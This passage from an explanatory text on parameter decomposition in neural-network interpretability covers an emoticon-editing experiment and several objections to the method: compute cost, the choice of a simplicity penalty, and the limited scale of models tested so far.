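Editing the model tests the decomposition on an intervention it was not fitted to. Bushnaq and colleagues took a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them with "o", a surprised face. The edit worked but had side effects, and a standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and changes elsewhere. With 10 examples, fine-tuning did better than the edit on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. The result shows that a predictable edit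 is possible, but they picked this case because it looked easy, so it doesn't show that most subcomponents allow one.

### Objections to parameter decomposition

Memory and compute limit the method. An earlier version stored each component as a full copy of the model's weights. Subcomponents confined to one matrix need much less of both, but a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be assembled afterwards, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune that step carefully. The method also can't check every combination of subcomponents. Switching 9,972 of them on or off at a single position gives 2⁹⁹⁷² possibilities, so the method can only sample them, and a more thorough adversary requires more runs of the model.

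The results also depend on what counts as simple. A subcomponent has the form uvᵀ, but two unrelated circuits can share that form. If they read along v₁ and v₂ and both write along u, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is still a single subcomponent. To discourage such mergers, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. For one that is fully important N times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to N log₂(1 + N). A merged subcomponent used 100 times costs about 666, while two separate ones used 50 times each cost about 567 in total.

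Researchers must choose the strength of this penalty, so they still have to decide, indirectly, how finely to divide a network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of simplicity and no reason to think theirs is the best. They want short descriptions of what the network computes, and they use a short list of weights only as a proxy.

Scale is the remaining objection. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the published results cover models of up to about 100 million parameters, ten to a thousand times smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have released sparse dictionaries. It adds that nobody has tested whether the method separates real circuits from interference in a model where the interference is known, and that no outside group has audited the results.
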